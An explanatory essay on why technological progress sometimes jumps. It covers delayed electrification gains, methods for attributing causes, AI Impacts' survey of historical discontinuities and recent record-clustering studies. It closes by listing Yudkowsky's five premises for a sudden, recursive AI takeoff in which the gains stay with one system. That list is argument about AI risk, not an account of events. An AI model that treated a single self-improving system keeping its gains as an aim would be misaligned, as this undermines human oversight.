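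The surge was also broad, with 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries improving faster than in the previous decade. The exception, transport equipment, had already done unusually well in the 1910s. David and Wright compare this pattern to yeast making a whole loaf rise, rather than mushrooms springing up here and there. Such widespread improvement suggests a common cause, and electricity was one of the few things nearly every factory had begun to use.

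The way steam-powered factories worked helps explain the delay. A single large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. At first, many owners who bought electric motors used them to turn sections of the old shafting, an arrangement called group drive. This left the building and layout much as they were.

The largest gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, and managers could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. Workers spent less time moving materials back and forth, and they could repair or rearrange one part of the factory without stopping the rest. Electrification became a cascade because the motor made possible other kinds of improvement, in buildings, layout and the organization of work.

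Most owners still had good reasons to wait. Suppose an old factory costs $80,000 a year to run and its owner has already paid for the building. A new electric factory would cost $90,000 a year, with $60,000 for running it and $30,000 for repaying the loan to build it. Someone starting from nothing would choose the electric one, but the owner of the old factory would lose $10,000 a year by switching. If cheaper electricity then reduces the running cost to $45,000, the new factory costs $75,000 a year in total and the owner should switch. When many owners face similar costs, many may switch within a few years without any new discovery.

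Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, as power companies built larger stations and connected them over wider areas. State regulators had replaced many local ones, which made such networks easier to build. In the 1920s businesses were investing heavily in new factories, which they could design for electricity from the start.

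Labour also became more expensive. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than they had been a decade earlier. Employers had more reason to save labour and to keep experienced workers. They also preferred people with a high-school education, who could more easily learn one new task after another. Henry Ford's moving assembly line was spreading at the same time, and Ford let others study it.

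These changes make it hard to say how much of the surge came from electricity. David's 1990 comparison of industries linked about half of the acceleration to growth in the capacity of motors driving individual machines. Firms that bought many motors may also have been better managed or quicker to adopt the assembly line, so this link does not prove that the motors caused half of the acceleration. David and Wright think the surge came from electrification and the new labour market together.

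Britain's manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War. Output for each pound's worth of buildings and equipment rose in every group of British industries, as it did in most American ones. This supports the idea that electricity had a broad effect of its own. But Britain gained much less than the United States, even though its factories were about as electrified by the end of the 1930s. David and Wright suggest this was because American firms had more experience with high wages and American schools supplied more of the workers that electric factories needed.

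The delay makes it hard to infer an insight from a jump in productivity, or a jump from an insight. In the earlier example with 1,000 problems, researchers solve problems ten times as fast as soon as they have the insight. Anyone who expected every great insight to work this way would have concluded from American factories in 1900 that the dynamo was unimportant. By the surge in 1925, Faraday's discovery was nearly a century old, so a search for a recent discovery to explain the surge would have missed it. The longer the delay, the more other changes could also have caused the jump.

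The delay also varies. Crafts estimates that steam had its main effect on productivity 80 to 100 years after Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Countries that adopted electricity later could learn from American mistakes. Britain set up a Central Electricity Board only in 1926, built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and had caught up in factory electrification within a few years.

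## Why causes are hard to separate

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that history offers plenty of cascades, "even if untangling the causality is difficult". It is difficult because any claim about a cause is partly a claim about what would have happened without it. If electric motors caused the productivity surge of the 1920s, American factories would have improved less without them, but nobody can observe how those factories would have done. Historians can only estimate it or look for similar places that lacked the motors.

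Showing that one event caused another doesn't reveal the mechanism. An invention might have led to the next one by making it possible (a cascade), by paying for more of the same work (a cycle), or by making many problems easier to solve at once (an insight).

### Gaps in the record

A cause has to come before its effect, but the order of events is often uncertain. Historians usually credit Gutenberg with casting metal type in quantity by about 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) describes a computer analysis of a papal document that Gutenberg printed in 1456. The analysis found hundreds of different versions of each letter, which suggests that he was still casting only a few at a time. Other printers may have helped work out mass production later. If so, printing was a business before anyone could mass-produce type, the technique that supposedly started it.

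Causes are also hard to separate when there is only one case, as with the human brain. If ten things changed shortly before a jump, the cause could be any one of them or any combination, which makes 1,023 possibilities. If only five of those changes also came before a second jump with the same cause, 31 possibilities remain. Without a second case, a historian has to choose among all 1,023 on other grounds.

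One event can also seem to cause another when both have the same cause. In the nineteenth-century United States, farmland near railways was worth more than farmland elsewhere. Fertile land would have been valuable anyway and would also have attracted railway builders, so the difference does not prove that railways raised land values, although earlier researchers concluded that they did. *Railroads and Local Economic Development* therefore compares changes in counties that gained a railway in the 1850s with changes in counties that already had one or still had none. This removes the effect of permanent advantages such as good soil, but not the effect of a boom that began just before the railway came.

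Causation can also run both ways. A railway helps a town to grow, which gives a company more reason to build railways there. In Kremer's loop between population and ideas, it is more useful to ask how strong each link is, for example how many more ideas people would have if the population doubled and nothing else changed. It makes little sense to ask which was the real cause, because each affects the other.

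Finally, people forget the chains of invention that stopped. If 1,000 inventions each have a 50% chance of leading to another, and every later invention has the same chance, about eight chains will still be going after seven rounds. A historian who studied only those eight would find that each invention had led to another, and might greatly overestimate how often this happens. People in Avignon and Haarlem were trying to develop printing at about the same time as Gutenberg, but their attempts are much less famous.

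### Dividing the credit

Better records would help with all these problems, but they would not settle how to divide the credit between complements.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units. Either of two inventions alone would raise output to 105, but both together would raise it to 200. With both in use, removing either one would lower output from 200 to 105, a loss of 95. Measured this way, their contributions add up to 190, although the total gain is only 100. Crediting each invention with the 5 units it adds alone gives a total of 10, leaving 90 units of the gain unassigned.

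One solution is to average each invention's contribution over the possible orders of arrival. If A comes first, it adds 5 and B then adds 95, while if B comes first, it adds 5 and A then adds 95. Each invention adds 50 on average, and the two shares sum to 100. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and it works for any number of inventions.

This division is fair in that it gives two equally useful inventions equal credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen in any situation. Losing A would reduce the benefit by 95 units, not 50. Buying A for 20 units is worthwhile if B already exists, but not if B never will. The average also doesn't show how hard each invention was to make or how soon somebody else would have made it. If a rival would have invented A a year later, A's inventor brought the benefits forward by only a year.

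Printing had even more complements. Dittmar lists movable type, a suitably oily ink, skill in working the press, and printers with an unusual mix of mechanical and intellectual abilities. Paper was also essential. If printing needed all five, each would receive a fifth of the credit. But paper mills had existed in Europe since the tenth century, while the type and ink were new. Someone asking why printing began in the fifteenth century rather than the thirteenth should give the new parts more weight than this equal split does.

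Judging inventions by what the world would lose without them gives too much credit to complements and too little to substitutes. For example, canals and railways are substitutes if either alone would raise output from 100 to 150 but both together would raise it only to 155. Losing either one would then reduce output by only 5, so the two losses sum to 10, although the two inventions together add 55.

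### Growth accounting

Growth accounting, the method behind the estimates of steam's contribution, divides an economy's growth among its sources. In its simplest form,

growth of output per worker = (capital's share of income × growth of capital per worker) + residual

Capital here means machines, buildings and other equipment. If output per worker grows by 2% a year, capital per worker grows by 3%, and the owners of capital receive a third of all income, then extra capital explains one percentage point of growth. The other point is the residual, which economists call total factor productivity and often treat as a measure of better technology, although it also includes anything they failed to measure.

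Economists can estimate how much a single industry contributed to overall productivity growth by weighting the industry's own productivity growth by its size. For example, a 2015 draft of Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* reports that mechanized cotton spinning contributed a quarter of the productivity growth in British industry between 1780 and 1860.

The quarter of growth attributed to cotton may overstate how much would have been lost without it. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, explains that growth accounting in effect assumes the resources a new technology uses would otherwise have been idle. Without spinning machines, investors might have put their money into breweries, which would also have produced something.

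Timing also affects how important each invention appears. If invention A had arrived in 1800 and B in 1850, growth accounting would record 5 units of growth after A and 95 after B. This would accurately show when output rose, but it would make B look far more important than A.

The method can also miss benefits that appear outside the industry using the new technology. Economists have found no sign in national figures that the printing press raised productivity or income per person. One explanation is that printing was too small an industry to matter much. But if cheap books helped merchants learn arithmetic and bookkeeping, much of the benefit would have appeared in trade, where nobody would have attributed it to printing.

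### America without railways

The economic historian Robert Fogel tried to estimate a world without an invention directly. Many historians thought railways had been essential to American growth. Fogel objected that nearly everyone's using them did not prove this, because people would have switched from canals even if railways had been only slightly cheaper. He asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to move the same goods between the same places without railways. He called the answer the social saving:

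social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity carried with the new technology

Anyone who calls railways indispensable is making a claim about a world without them. Traditional historians regarded such imaginary worlds as close to science fiction, according to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?*, but Fogel at least described his in enough detail for others to criticize.

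The estimated saving from railways depended heavily on what would have replaced them. If wagons were the only alternative, the saving was more than a third of national income. With canals available, the saving on farm goods moving between regions was only about 1%. Many farms were far from any canal, so Fogel used detailed maps to plan 37 more, totalling 5,000 miles. He also allowed for better roads and for land farmers would have abandoned. With these adjustments, the saving on farm goods moving within regions could be as low as 0.8% of national product. Even without them, he put the saving for all freight at no more than 4.7%, which an economy growing at 4% a year would make up in about 14 months.

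Critics gave reasons why this estimate might be too high or too low. Boyd and Walton pointed out that Fogel's method assumes people would have shipped just as much at the old, higher price. If shipments fall in proportion as the price rises, his figure for farm goods drops by 28%. Fogel accepted that researchers should estimate how shipments respond to price.

This error becomes much larger when an invention makes something far cheaper. If a journey's price falls from $10 to $1 and the number of journeys rises from 100 to 1,000, the social saving is $9,000. But most of those journeys were not worth $10 to the people who made them. If the number of journeys is always inversely proportional to the price, the benefit to travellers is about $2,300. Leunig concludes that the method suits small improvements much better than great inventions, which limits its use for studying discontinuities.

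Paul David, however, argued that cheap transport let other industries operate on a larger scale, and that the benefits might be ten times the social saving. He gave no examples, but Leunig suggests the Sears mail-order company, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages. Canals could hardly have delivered so many goods quickly and reliably to customers nationwide. Peter McClelland added that canals might have become more expensive if crowded, or cheaper if heavier traffic had justified larger boats.

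Newer studies account for more of the economy's response. Donaldson and Hornbeck, in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, calculate how losing every railway in 1890 would have affected each county's access to markets. They estimate that American farmland would have lost 64% of its value. Extra canals would have prevented only 13% of that loss, and better country roads 20%. Farmland was only one part of the economy, so the 64% is not directly comparable with Fogel's 4.7%, but the result suggests that the canals he proposed would have been a poor replacement for railways.

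ITIF's *US GDP Would Have Been 25 Percent Lower in 1890 Without Railroads* (2020) reports an even larger effect, based on Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg's work on manufacturing. Many factories had been producing less than was worthwhile, so when railways brought them more customers, the extra output was worth more than it cost to make. Fogel could not find this benefit because he kept the goods and their destinations the same.

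Estimates for one of history's best-documented technologies range from under 5% to 25% of national output, largely because researchers make different assumptions about what else would have changed without it. A similar calculation for farming or writing would be little better than a guess, because there are no price or freight records to work from.

### A blockade and a secret

Sometimes a possible cause is present in some places and not others by accident, which lets researchers compare them. Economists call this a natural experiment.

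The Napoleonic Wars produced one in French cotton spinning. In the mid-eighteenth century, Britain and France each spun about 3 million pounds of cotton yarn a year. By 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies and France about 900. The French knew about the new machines. Their government sent industrial spies, paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders and subsidized French firms. But French machine-spun yarn still cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn in London.

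The Napoleonic Wars disrupted trade from 1803, and from late 1806 Napoleon tried to keep all British goods out of Europe. Merchants smuggled them in by longer routes, mainly through southern Europe. This made British yarn much harder to get in northern France but changed little in the south. Juhász measured the shortest route from London to each French department, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land because sea transport was cheaper. The average distance rose from 379 kilometres to 1,055, with the largest proportional increases in the north-west.

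Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanical cotton spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million. In 1803, the two departments with the most spindles were near Lyon. By 1812, the top two were on the Channel coast, and firms near the Spanish border were going bankrupt. Departments whose routes to London had lengthened more gained more spindles per person. The predicted difference in gains between a department at the 75th percentile of lengthening and one at the 25th was about as large as the average department's entire capacity in 1812.

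A general boom in the north could have produced the same pattern, so Juhász also looked at wool spinning and leather tanning. Neither industry had new machines or traded as much with Britain, and neither grew faster where the routes had lengthened. Protection from British competition is therefore the most likely explanation for the growth in cotton.

The effect also lasted after the wars. In the draft, each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to about three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The published version, Juhász (2018), finds that these areas also had higher industrial value added per person until the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

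These results suggest that entrepreneurs needed a chance to learn by using an invention, not just to know about it, and that once an area had started spinning, it kept attracting more. This looks like a cycle, but Juhász cannot separate the effect of learning from the other advantages of having many mills close together. Comparing regions also cannot show how much France gained as a whole, since some mills in the north may have replaced mills in the south. France kept tariffs on British cotton after the wars, so French spinners never faced completely free trade, although their exports did grow.

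The same policy might not work today. Juhász warns that multinational firms can now move technology and skilled people between countries much more easily (American Economic Association, 2017).

In a study of printing, Dittmar found that European cities with a press before 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one, although they had grown no faster in the century before. But printers may have chosen cities with good prospects. To separate the effect of the press from the effect of those prospects, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked. The method of casting type was at first a secret known to only a few men in Mainz, and most early printers had trained with them or with their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for a reason that had little to do with their prospects.

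Distance from Mainz had no clear relationship with city growth before printing, but afterwards cities closer to Mainz grew faster. As a check, Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no statistically significant effect for any of them.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. A simple comparison of cities suggests that printing accounted for 18% of city growth in the sixteenth century, while the calculation based on distance gives 68%. Both figures assume that cities with presses did not take people from cities without them. But more people died than were born in cities at the time, so cities grew only by attracting migrants. Some of the growth may have come from people moving between cities, with no gain for Europe as a whole.

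Most of the benefit went to ports. In other cities the effect was small and could easily have been chance. Dittmar argues that printed handbooks on arithmetic and bookkeeping were most valuable to merchants with access to cheap sea transport. If so, printing and ports were complements, and asking how much of a port's growth came from the press alone raises the same problem as inventions A and B. The evidence is limited, though, because only 16 of the 45 ports in this comparison had an early press.

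### Telling the mechanisms apart

Cascades, cycles and insights should leave different evidence if researchers record more than total output.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Later advances appear only where the earlier ones they need already exist, and the same effort produces more of them | A later advance appears without the earlier one, or effort rises as fast as the number of advances |
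| Cycle | A temporary boost leads to a lasting or growing lead | The lead shrinks once the boost ends |
| Insight | Many unrelated problems become cheaper to solve at about the same time, but only for people who know the idea | Only one problem becomes cheaper, or costs fall just as much for people who have never heard of the idea |

None of these tests is perfect. For example, the growing lead in French cotton passes the test for a cycle, but the whole French industry was expanding, so part of the increase from one extra spindle to five or six may only reflect a region keeping its share. Several mechanisms can also operate at once, since an insight may start a cascade whose profits pay for more research.

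Cascades, cycles and insights can be impossible to distinguish using only a record of output. Suppose a field makes 10 discoveries in its first decade, then 20, 40 and 80 in the next three. A cycle could produce this record if each decade's discoveries earned enough money to double the number of researchers for the next decade. A cascade could produce it if the number of researchers stayed the same but each discovery made two more discoveries possible. New insights could also produce it if one came at the start of each later decade and halved the work needed to solve every problem.

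Staff records would identify the cycle, because the number of researchers rose only in that case. Someone could tell the cascade from the insights by looking at old problems unrelated to the new discoveries, which would have become easier to solve only after an insight.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, show that the same confusion can arise with hyperbolic curves. They model world population with growth that depends on the number of possible pairs of people:

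dN/dt = a × N²

Here N is the population and a is a constant. For major milestones in the history of life and civilization, they use combinations of any number of earlier milestones:

dM/dt = v × e^(bM)

M is the number of milestones so far, and v and b are constants. Under the first equation, the population follows a hyperbola. Under the second, the rate of new milestones does too, while their total rises much more slowly. Bellina and colleagues argue that earlier writers were wrong to conclude from the matching shapes that one process was behind both. They also note that the infinite values in such curves come from treating time as continuous. If growth happens in separate steps, as it does in the real world, the total can rise extremely fast but never reaches infinity on a particular date.

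The long record of world output can likewise be read as either one continuous acceleration or Hanson's separate growth modes. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* estimates that since 10,000 BC the growth rate has risen with output to the power of 0.55, which means that growth accelerates by about 46% each time output doubles. *A note on historical economic growth* calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

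The two readings can fit the same past but lead to different forecasts. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that someone who believes in growth modes might expect slower growth while the current mode lasts, and then, at some point, a new and possibly much faster mode.

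## How often jumps occur and what produces them

World output is only one series, so it can't show how common jumps are. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to particle accelerators. The researchers found 88 occasions on which a trend made at least ten years' worth of progress at its past rate in a single step. Many of these meant little, because the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to predict the next point. But ten events clearly put an established trend more than a century ahead.

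These ten events affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. On average, 14% of a trend's total progress came from such jumps, although they made up only 1.4% of new data points. In trends with at least one jump, the share was 38%.

The 12 trends overlap. Three measure the height of tall structures in slightly different ways, and the Pyramid of Djoser produced the jump in all three. Two more measure ship size, and the *Great Eastern* produced the jump in both. If we count areas of technology instead, 9 of the 21 (43%) had a large, clear jump. The percentage therefore depends partly on how one divides technology into trends.

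### Looking for jumps

These figures are probably much too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then studied some of those it could find data for.

Suppose that 50 out of every 1,000 trends contain a large jump, and that these trends are ten times as likely to attract attention. If researchers pick 20% of the trends with a jump and 2% of the others, they will study 10 with a jump and 19 without. About 34% of their sample will contain a jump, compared with 5% of all trends.

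AI Impacts therefore calls its frequencies a loose upper bound. However, some of the records were short and may leave out earlier or later jumps, which would make the frequencies too low. Grace ended the project thinking that large jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team found many where it had not been looking for them. A random sample would help, but it is hard to say what to sample from. A complete list of trends would include measures too far from anyone's concerns to be worth studying, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, an example AI Impacts gives.

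An invention's fame was a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. The researchers expected penicillin to have a visible effect on syphilis statistics, but American deaths from the disease fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. The previous drug seems to have worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but American cotton production was already growing just as quickly before it.

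Jumps often came with lasting changes in the growth rate. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. No more than 6 of the other 23 trends had any discontinuity. Some of this overlap comes from the method, which tends to count the first point on a faster trend as a jump. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress, though not necessarily for long. For example, after the burst of pyramid building that began with Djoser, nobody built a taller structure for nearly 4,000 years.

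### What caused the ten largest jumps?

The AI Impacts team scored each event from 0 to 5 for how fundamentally new its approach was. These scores are judgments, and the team was less certain of four of them. The causes in the last column are also judgments, based largely on Grace's descriptions.

| Event | Jump in years | Novelty score | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 8,500 | 1 (uncertain) | Ambition and effort |
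| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | about 400 | 1.5 (uncertain) | Ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 | 5 | Distance threshold, helped by persistence |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | 1,335 | 1 | Better cable, helped by persistence |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | 1 | Unusual military demand |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | 4 | Range threshold |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | 132 | 1 (uncertain) | Demand, possibly with an insight |
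| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | 5 | Insight, cycle and heavy spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | about 500 | 4 | Range threshold |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | 140 | 2 (uncertain) | Discovery followed by a cascade |

Six of the ten events scored 2 or less, so most of these jumps did not need a fundamentally new approach. Cascades, cycles and insights appear in only three rows, and one of those is doubtful. Grace leaves open whether insights cause more jumps than steady work on known methods does.

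The table is weak evidence of how common each cause is, because four of its ten events involve crossing the Atlantic, and an ocean creates thresholds. A telegraph cable, for example, carries no messages until it reaches the other side.

### Steady progress that crosses a threshold

Between 1841 and 1909, ocean liners raised the record speed for crossing the Atlantic by about 15 knots, to 26. In 1919 a bomber crossed nonstop at an average of 106 knots. At the liners' rate of improvement, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. They took ten, so the jump was equal to about 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

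Planes had been improving steadily, but the record for crossing the ocean jumped only when a plane first had enough range to make the trip. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a discontinuity.

When k passed 1 in Fermi's pile, the chain reaction itself began to behave differently. By contrast, a plane with just enough range to cross the ocean flies much like one with slightly too little, but only the first can set a transatlantic record. Improvements in planes may well have involved cascades or insights, but those would not explain why the record jumped in 1919 instead of rising gradually.

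Missiles had to cross a similar threshold, and in their case physics links range to speed. Most of a ballistic missile's flight is unpowered, so it travels like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees lands at a distance of

2u² ÷ g

where u is its horizontal speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Going nine times as far therefore requires three times the speed.

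AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates the speed of the first intercontinental missile, the Soviet R-7, at about 10,000 knots. The true figure could have been as low as 5,000, but the jump would still equal more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. It would fall below a century only if the missile's horizontal speed were under 2,314 knots, and at that speed the missile would have landed less than 300 kilometres away. Any missile able to cross the Atlantic in 1957 had to break the speed record by a very large margin.

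### Superconductors

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For the first one, discovered in 1911, that limit was 4.2 kelvin (K), or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. By 1973 the highest known limit was still only 23 K, and the leading theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 K.

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two researchers at IBM, found a ceramic of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen that superconducts at temperatures up to 35 K. The physicist Ching-Wu Chu replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 K in 1987. Another copper-based ceramic reached 105 K the same year, and by 1988 the record was around 125 K.

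AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020) reports that the 1986 material was a jump equal to 26 years of progress at the previous rate, and Chu's was a jump equal to 140 years. Up to 1986, the record had risen by an average of 0.41 K a year. At that rate, the 58 K increase from the first material to the second would have taken 141 years, but it took one. Over the following years, the record rose by an average of 5.7 K a year.

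This looks like a cascade. The first ceramic was only modestly ahead of the trend, but it came from an area few people had thought worth searching, and much better materials turned out to be nearby. The case also passes an important test for a cascade, because Chu's material was a modification of the earlier one. The novelty scores fit too, since the researchers gave the 1986 material 3.5 and Chu's, which made the larger jump, only 2.

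However, the number of people searching also rose. In March 1987, one session of the American Physical Society's meeting included 51 presentations on the new superconductors. More searchers would have found more materials even if good ones had been no easier to find, so the cascade probably doesn't explain all of the later progress. But extra effort alone is unlikely to explain why the record rose from 35 K to 93 K in about a year, after rising only 31 degrees in the previous 75 years.

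Three decades after the jump in temperature, the rapid revolution in technology that many of the speakers expected had still not happened.

### The atomic bomb

Several causes combined to produce the jump in explosive power from nuclear weapons. The jump was so large because splitting atoms releases far more energy per kilogram than any chemical reaction, so even a crude bomb would far outperform the best chemical explosive. Physicists had only recently discovered that atoms could split, and this discovery counts as an insight in Yudkowsky's sense because the same knowledge allowed engineers to design both reactors and bombs. The chain reaction is a cycle, and without it nobody could have released the energy all at once.

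Heavy spending mainly explains when the atomic bomb arrived. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. With less money, the bomb would have come later, but the jump in explosive power would have been almost as large. Chemical explosives had doubled in power only about twice in a thousand years. The bomb's jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at that rate, and a 20-year delay would have reduced it by only about 20 years.

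Grace adds that scientists learned nuclear weapons were possible only when it was already worth spending enormous sums to build them. If they had known decades earlier, they might have started with small projects, but it is hard to see how they could have built a series of gradually more powerful bombs. A bomb needs enough material to sustain a chain reaction, and any bomb that works well is far more powerful than TNT.

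### Effort and ambition

The telegraph also shows how effort can affect the date of a jump more than its size. Cyrus Field, an American businessman, seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable across the Atlantic. The 1858 cable failed after about a month, but Field kept raising money after others had lost interest. Grace thinks he may have brought fast communication across the ocean forward by years, but that he hardly affected the size of either jump. The second cable was itself a large improvement, carrying a short message about 78 times as fast as the first.

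Effort and ambition can also determine the size of a jump. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been so large mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea. It lost money for years and never filled its holds.

In 1918 the German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, mostly to frighten people. Its shells rose about 42 kilometres, two and a half times the previous record. (Grace gives the earlier record as about one mile, but this must be a mistake, because a balloon had reached four and a half miles in 1803.) The gun carried a small shell, needed new barrels often and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. An army could perhaps have built one years earlier but had no reason to.

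Yudkowsky doesn't list effort as a cause, though his wider theory includes the resources that go into a search. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun fit even this theory poorly. In each case, someone decided to pay for far more of one quality than anyone had wanted before, and neither project seems to have depended on finding a rare design after a longer search.

The George Washington Bridge in New York is harder to classify. Its main span was about 3,500 feet long, nearly twice the previous record of 1,850 feet. The crossing was unusually valuable, and the bridge is now the world's busiest for motor vehicles. But its engineers also used a new theory that let them build a much thinner bridge without the usual supporting trusses. The theory would count as an insight if it made many long bridges cheaper. Grace isn't sure why the bridge was so far ahead.

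Jumps like these are easiest to produce when a measure covers only one feature of a product. AI Impacts separated such features, such as ship size, from measures closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day. The 16 trends in product features had 73 of the 88 discontinuities, an average of 4.6 each. The six trends closer to a product's purpose had only two, and neither was large. This supports Grace's guess that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most. A designer who can sacrifice accuracy, cost and reliability can raise one figure dramatically, but this rarely makes the whole product much better. But six trends are too few to put much weight on the exact difference.

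### Advances in electronic components

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, combined about 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components, a much larger set that was not chosen for famous jumps. For each capability, such as the speed of a memory chip, they found the level that only the best 1% of products passed in each year, and defined the frontier as the highest such level so far. They counted a rise in the frontier of more than about 26% as a substantial advance, and treated advances in consecutive years as one episode.

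The closest analysis covered 29 hand-picked capabilities. Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted only one year. In 73 three-year periods that began with an advance, the first gain supplied an average of 79.3% of the total improvement, measured in logarithms so that equal percentage gains count equally.

By the same measure, the first year of the superconductor boom accounted for only about 24% of the improvement between 1986 and 1988. Progress in components therefore seems to come mostly in isolated jumps, with few cascades as strong as the one in superconductors.

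But we should expect mostly single-year episodes if advances are rare. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, about 11% of yearly observations were substantial advances. If each year had an independent 11% chance of an advance, about 89% of episodes would last one year, slightly more than M'Hamdi and Jeong found in their smaller set. The comparison is rough because the smaller set may have had a higher rate of advances, but it provides no evidence that one advance made another less likely.

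The figure of 79.3% has a similar problem, because every period in the calculation starts with an unusually good year. If a capability typically gains 5 units a year but gains 38 in one exceptional year, and the next two years are typical, the first year accounts for 38 of the 48 units, or 79%, without any special mechanism. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that they have not compared their results with models of smooth progress or rare events. They also warn that gaps in the data can make several years of progress look like one.

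A cascade could also run from one capability to another. To test whether conditions in the wider market could predict an advance, M'Hamdi and Jeong added 20 indicators to a model that used only the frontier's past movement. The indicators included competition between manufacturers, changes in the range of products and recent advances in related capabilities.

The extra data made forecasts worse. The researchers measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a capability that was about to advance than to one that was not, where guessing would score 50%. The score fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and it fell in 15 of the 19 test years. When the larger model gave an advance a 20% to 30% chance, one followed only about 11% of the time.

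This is some evidence against strong, predictable links between related components, but the test was weak. The researchers added all 20 indicators together, so a useful one could have been lost among the others. They also treated capabilities as related if they belonged to the same product category, without checking whether an advance in one would help engineers improve another. They did not include prices or sales, which might have shown what buyers wanted.

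### Do new records come in clusters?

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) found much clearer signs of clustering. They studied 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, protein structures, AI, programming contests and Formula 1 racing. They measured time by the number of attempts, so a burst of records can't be explained by more people trying.

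In all nine fields, the number of records grew faster than it would if every attempt were an independent draw from an unchanging range of possibilities, but slower than if every attempt had the same chance of setting a record. In the first case, the chance that attempt number n sets a record is 1/n, so we would expect about 7.5 records in the first 1,000 attempts and about 14.4 in the first million. In the second case, a thousand times as many attempts would bring a thousand times as many records.

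The longer a field had gone without a record, the longer it also usually had to wait for the next one. Yin and Wang explain this with a model in which a solution has many parts. Some attempts change one part of the best solution so far, and others replace the whole solution. When somebody improves one part, the search moves to a part nobody has worked on yet, where improvements are easier to find.

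In this model, the chance that the next record takes at least w more attempts is roughly

1 ÷ [(1 + w/n) × (1 + w/Q)]

where n is the number of attempts so far and Q is the number since the last record. Suppose people have made 10,000 attempts. If the last record came 10 attempts ago, the chance of another within the next 100 is about 91%. If it came 1,000 attempts ago, the chance is only about 10%.

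Yin and Wang call these runs of improvements cascades, but they need not be cascades in Yudkowsky's sense. The parts in the model have separate scores, so improving one does not make another possible or easier. Records cluster because people switch from a part they have already refined to a fresh one. Some of the clustering in the data might also come from differences between tasks, since an easy task would have short waits both before and after each record.

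Their results are compatible with those for electronic components, because Yin and Wang counted every record, however small, while M'Hamdi and Jeong counted only increases above 26%. An isolated large jump followed by many small refinements would fit both sets of results.

Programming contests give better evidence that people build on one another's advances. In some contests, everyone could see the leading solutions from the start, while in others they became visible only after two days. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the solutions as in an equal period when they could not. Being able to copy the leader clearly helped, although many of the extra records may have been tiny changes to someone else's entry.

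In data-science contests that kept solutions secret, the current record holder set new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply. Yin and Wang attribute this to the leader's access to the best solution. But record holders are probably also more skilled than most of their rivals, and might have stayed ahead even if everyone could see their work.

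## From past jumps to sudden progress in AI

Yudkowsky studied past jumps mainly because he expected AI to produce a bigger one. His inference from history to AI rests on five claims, although he never listed them in this form:

1. Cascades, cycles and insights have produced jumps in the past.
2. AI research is open to all three.
3. AI adds recursion, because an AI can improve the machinery that does the improving.
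4. The resulting feedback can pass the threshold above which it sustains itself.
5. The gains stay with one system or project.

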